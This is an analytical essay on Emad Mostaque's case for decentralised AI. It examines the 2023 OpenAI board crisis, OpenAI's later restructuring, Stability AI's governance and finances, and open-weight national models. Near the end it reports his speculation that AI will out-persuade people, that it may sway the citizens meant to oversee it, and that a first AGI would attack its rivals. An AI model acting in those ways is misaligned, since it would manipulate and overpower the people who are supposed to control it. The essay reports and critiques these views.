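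Stability's own data soon showed why such standards might be useful. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed about 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the public collection from which Stability had drawn its training images. Researchers could find them because the collection was public, which supports Mostaque's case for disclosure. But disclosure is not enough, since the collection had been public for more than a year and a half by then. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required a mild form of what he proposed, with companies publishing a summary of the training data for new general-purpose models.

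Mostaque proposed national models as a way to reduce dependence on companies like OpenAI. He told Diamandis that Stability was training models for half a dozen countries and planned to give ownership to their citizens. Adapting a bitcoin slogan about people who leave their coins with an exchange, he said that people who do not own their models do not own their minds. There is no sign that Stability handed over any such model before he left four months later.

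Switzerland has since shown that the idea is feasible. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with documented training data. No foreign company can withdraw it, which addresses the complaint Mostaque had illustrated with Ukraine. But it was less capable than the best closed models, and training it required a supercomputer with thousands of American-designed chips.

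Whoever governs a national model will also have to decide which requests it refuses, who may change it and how to settle disagreements between its managers and overseers, which OpenAI's directors had just failed to do. In a country without free elections, the government would probably control a model that nominally belonged to the citizens. Open weights would limit the government's control over copies that people had already downloaded, but not over what went into the model.

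Mostaque expected many national models to be safer than a few global ones, because in a monoculture, where everyone relies on the same model, one flaw affects them all. He also said that merging models from different cultures improves their performance. In March 2024, for example, the Japanese company Sakana AI combined the parameters of a Japanese language model and two English models trained for mathematics. The merged model solved 52 per cent of a set of mathematics questions in Japanese, compared with 30 per cent for the best of the original three. But all three descended from the same French model, Mistral 7B, and this kind of merging generally requires a common ancestor. Countries that trained their models independently would get more of the resilience Mostaque wanted, but could not easily merge them.

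He kept to this plan when he left Stability. Silicon Republic reported that he left to "pursue decentralised AI" and that he called for more transparent and distributed governance. He wrote on X, "Not going to beat centralised AI with more centralised AI."

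## Does the evidence support his conclusion about who should control AI?

Five days after he resigned from Stability AI, Mostaque told Diamandis that the trouble on OpenAI's board proved that central governance of such a powerful technology doesn't work. According to Ray Data Co's summary, *Why I'm Leaving My Company Immediately (Stability AI)*, he thought there were only one or two years left to build an alternative before centralised AI became the default. Other observers and participants thought the remedy was regulation or just a better board. Balaji Srinivasan agreed with him about decentralisation but blamed different people for the crisis.

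### Three other conclusions from the crisis

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they stood by the decision. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter* quotes them describing it as "an effort to salvage this self-regulatory structure". They thought the structure had been worth trying but had failed, because "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They therefore wanted governments to regulate AI companies. OODA Loop reported that Toner has since proposed specific checks, including outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework".

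The board members who tried to restrain OpenAI had the legal power to do so, and they knew the limits of that power better than any outside commentator. They also had a reason to blame profit incentives for their failure, since the other obvious explanation was their own mistakes.

OpenAI's new leaders blamed the old directors rather than the company's structure. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. WilmerHale had criticised the old directors for acting in haste and without a full inquiry, which suggests that more careful directors could have made the same structure work. In March 2024 OpenAI added directors who had run large organisations, tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up a whistleblower hotline. Nadella had already called the change of directors a first step towards more stable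 and better-informed governance. Such a board would presumably have investigated the complaints, consulted Microsoft and had a successor ready before it dismissed anyone.

Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, responded the day after the firing. According to CoinGape's *Balaji Srinivasan Calls for Decentralized AI After Sam Altman’s Termination* (2023), he warned that OpenAI was a single point of failure and that what happened to Altman could happen to any of its customers. He blamed people who fear an AI catastrophe, and wanted companies to be independent of "statist ideology".

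Srinivasan's explanation has some support. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, as Platformer pointed out, and many effective altruists consider AI a threat to human survival. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, and Toner said that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. But the firing needed four votes, and later evidence suggests the directors acted mainly because they distrusted Altman. Srinivasan's explanation therefore accounts better for their willingness to put the company at risk than for their decision to fire Altman.

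### Whether the board had too much power or too little

Mostaque thought that a few unelected directors had too much power, while Toner and McCauley's argument implies that the directors had too little. Both views are partly right, but the outcome better supports Toner and McCauley's.

If the directors had been as powerful as Mostaque feared, Altman would have stayed fired. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* shows how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft and outside investors. It quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, and notes that, after the firing, outside investors considered revaluing OpenAI's equity at zero.

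A better board might have avoided some of this by showing the staff its evidence before they took sides, but it could not have removed their financial interest in the outcome. The chapter considers ways to change that interest, such as giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets, or borrowing through bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it keeps to its social aims. But someone has to measure safety, harm may appear years after employees have collected their shares, and few investors would buy such bonds. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not rely on private arrangements to deal with it.

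Regulation would have addressed two of the directors' difficulties. They depended on Altman for information about safety checks, but an outside auditor could have given them that information directly. The staff could threaten to move to Microsoft, which was not bound by OpenAI's mission, whereas a law would have applied to both companies. However, the directors would still have had to decide for themselves whether to trust Altman. Regulation also requires the central authority that Mostaque distrusts, and large companies can lobby a government as well as pressure a board.

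### Who can dismiss Altman now

Investors gained more influence over OpenAI's governance after the crisis. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. That December OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, secured 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to a revised plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original proposal and the old structure.

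Since October 2025 the commercial company, OpenAI Group, has had its own board, which can dismiss the chief executive, as most company boards can. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can replace those directors at any time. But the two boards have almost the same members. In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including Altman. All except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, and a second Foundation director was due to leave the company's board by that October. D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman in 2023, served with him on both boards.

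The Foundation can therefore overrule the company's directors only if its own directors are willing to overrule themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that this power would be "effectively meaningless" if the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company. This is a practical concern, since Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes them as largely deferring to Altman.

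Shareholders have also gained a formal say over the board. Delaware's attorney general announced that only the nonprofit could remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found that shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. On a board of seven, that means two people a year. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the company, the Foundation 26 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors 47 per cent. If votes were proportional to those stakes, shareholders could have removed a director against the Foundation's wishes, but only with Microsoft's support. Microsoft and the staff, who had to defeat the directors from outside in 2023, now have votes.

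The attorneys general preserved some important checks. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. Senior executives must be available to meet state officials at least quarterly. These commitments support Toner and McCauley's view that outside authorities can obtain safeguards that a company will not impose on itself. But the officials also accepted the end of the profit caps, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer end when OpenAI achieves AGI. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears this will encourage the Foundation to favour speed over caution.

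Mostaque does not appear to have commented publicly on the restructuring. He could reasonably point out that a small, overlapping group still makes the decisions and that the public elected none of them. But the attorneys general answer to the public, at least indirectly, and they won more concessions from OpenAI than the nonprofit's own directors did in 2023.

### Stability AI under Mostaque

Less than four weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman, one of Stability's largest investors tried to get rid of Mostaque. The hedge fund Coatue had co-led the 2022 investment in Stability with the venture capital firm Lightspeed. In a letter dated 24 October 2023, it called on him to resign and on Stability to negotiate a sale, according to Mathews and Garfinkle's *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (2024). Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that Coatue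 could not enforce this, because he held a majority of the votes and there was no mechanism for removing him.

By then Coatue and Lightspeed had both left the boardroom. The remaining directors were Mostaque, two of his executives and an early investor. His wife, also an executive, had held a seat until shortly before June 2023. OpenAI's directors, whom he criticised that November, could at least act on their concerns about the chief executive.

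Mostaque's position has a reasonable defence. Investors who want a return may press a company to close its models, and a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse. People who had downloaded Stable Diffusion did not need to trust Mostaque the way ChatGPT's users had to trust Altman. Joseph Jacks, another Stability investor, told Mathews and Garfinkle that Coatue and Lightspeed had tried to kick Mostaque "out of his own company".

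His votes, however, did not give Stability the money it needed for computing. The company had owed Amazon for computing before the 2022 investment cleared the debt, and by mid-2023 it was running low on cash again. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had no multibillion-dollar deal with a cloud provider. Lightspeed told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by the company's cash position and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard before. Former employees said the company had no clear strategy and gave its models away while looking for revenue elsewhere. Stability tried to raise another very large sum and failed. Intel and Supermicro did invest, but executives kept leaving.

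Mostaque resigned on 23 March 2024. His stated aim was to "fix" the concentration of power in AI, according to the headline of NYU Tandon's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’*. He gave Mathews and Garfinkle a more ordinary reason, saying that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business". He also told Diamandis that he was good at research and strategy but not at running a company, and that people had been calling for him to go since 2022. Two years later he linked his departure to his fear of an AI catastrophe.

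His critics give most weight to the money and the lost confidence. Mathews and Garfinkle describe a months-long pressure campaign and a company that had become a shell of what it once was. Ray Data Co observed that his new cause "conveniently" made him an independent voice just as he lost his corporate platform. These explanations are compatible. He had argued for open models since 2022, so the conviction was probably sincere, but Stability's troubles better explain why he left that month.

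The resignation did little to spread power. Two executives took over temporarily, and Mostaque was still the majority shareholder when he spoke to Diamandis. That June a group of investors led by Sean Parker, the former president of Facebook, refinanced Stability and installed a new chief executive. Mostaque had won the formal contest with his investors, and OpenAI's directors had briefly won theirs with Altman. In both companies, the people who supplied the money and the skilled work mattered more in the end.

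### Open weights and scarce computing power

Stability's decline also provides some of the best evidence for open release. In November 2023, OpenAI's customers had to worry that the service might collapse along with the company, but when Mostaque left Stability, nobody who had downloaded Stable Diffusion lost it. Srinivasan's warning about a single point of failure was correct in this respect, whatever the directors' motives were. Open models also benefit research, since, according to Chinmay Hegde of NYU Tandon, researchers need access to them to work on problems such as bias.

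But having a copy of an old model gives people no say over the next one. Whoever controlled Stability would decide whether the public got the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), which the company had announced but not yet released. The day before Mostaque resigned, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked on X whether his company should buy Stability and "open-source SD3".

Mostaque expected training to become so cheap that this would matter less. In March 2024 he projected that the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model like Meta's Llama 2 would fall from $10 million to under $10,000 within a year. Ray Data Co called this an aspiration that nobody had demonstrated. Even a thousandfold drop in cost would mostly help poorer countries reproduce existing models, because the richest companies could use the same savings to train better ones.

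He had become less optimistic by 2026. In *AI Will END Democracy Before We Even Notice*, a clip from an interview that July, he said that open models were catching up but that their makers lacked the chips to offer them to enough people. This is a considerable concession, because although anyone can download the weights of a very large model, few people own machines that can run it, and fewer still could run a thousand copies at once.

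A few months earlier, in Shapira's *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Mostaque had said that building superintelligence would require no more computing power than the world already had. He thought an open-weight Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters had matched the best models of the previous summer. His earlier claim about computing power sounds different from his later one, but the two are compatible, since there may be enough chips in total while a few companies own most of them.

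Mostaque still faces a dilemma. If large amounts of computing power remain decisive, publishing weights leaves most of the power with whoever owns the chips. If not, many groups will be able to build systems that he should find alarming, given his view of the risks. Publishing weights would then spread power much more effectively, but it would also spread the danger.

### Intelligent Internet and rationed AI

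Mostaque is trying to put decentralised AI into practice through Intelligent Internet, his company since Stability. He told Shapira that it was building open-source software to help governments make policy, teach children and manage people's health. A "state champion" in each place would run it like a utility, with every citizen owning part of the equity. He wanted something between a public and a private enterprise because he thought governments would not know what to do and companies had the wrong incentives. He proposed a British champion valued at £1 in Issa's *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it* (2026), the interview from which the July clip comes. It might give 1 per cent of its equity each year to the children born in the country.

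This proposal covers ownership in more detail than his 2023 plan for national models did, but it barely addresses control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that shareholders in a widely held company feel little responsibility for its conduct because each vote counts for so little. A company with tens of millions of citizen shareholders would be an extreme case. Its managers, engineers and chip suppliers could gain the kind of influence OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had in 2023. The plan for a free policy adviser for governments raises a similar question about control, since one of Mostaque's partners is Saudi Arabia's Future Investment Initiative, and Saudi Arabia is not a democracy.

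He told Issa that democracy was "in its final decade or two" and that AI would run every country within 30 or 40 years, largely because it was becoming more persuasive than people. He described the market for the most advanced models as "basically a duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. He expected the powerful to ration access to AI above a basic level by checking users' identities, storing their prompts and perhaps requiring licences, which users would get only by convincing an AI that they were patriotic.

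His example was Fable, a model made by Anthropic. He said that Anthropic had withdrawn it at the US government's behest and that users had just regained access after 18 days. If he is right about the cause, Fable illustrates dependence better than Ukraine did, because people had already built the model into their work. It also shows a drawback of Toner and McCauley's remedy, since a government with the power to stop a dangerous model could stop a safe one for political reasons. But a person who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not has good reason to want someone to hold that power.

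Mostaque told Shapira that he had put the risk from AI at 50 per cent for "a couple of years". That dates the estimate to around 2024, after the OpenAI crisis, although he had signed the statement on extinction risk before the crisis. This fits poorly with his complaint in November 2023 that fear of AGI had taken over the safety debate. He played down killer robots then, but in July 2026 he imagined a faulty software update causing a billion robots to kill people, and told Issa that even the 15 or 20 per cent risk most others estimate should be "the top of the agenda".

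Mostaque had argued that frightened people would accept central control, and his warnings about licences and rationing describe the same process. He is consistent about the danger of central control, but he can no longer easily say that other people pay too much attention to the threat from AI.

His forecasts also make his own remedy harder to defend. If AI becomes more persuasive than any politician, a national model could influence the citizens who are supposed to oversee it. He said in the July clip that whoever built AGI first would have to attack its rivals, because it could not tolerate an equal. A national model with far fewer chips would be an easy target. His answer, that "the only thing that can stop a bad AI is a good AI", works only if the good AI is roughly as capable as the bad one.

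In the same clip he said the public sector makes up 20 per cent of the world economy but accounts for none of the world's AI use. "None" is an exaggeration, but the gap suggests a more direct remedy than publishing weights. Governments could buy the chips and hire the engineers to run open models for public purposes, though they would then have to decide who controlled those chips.
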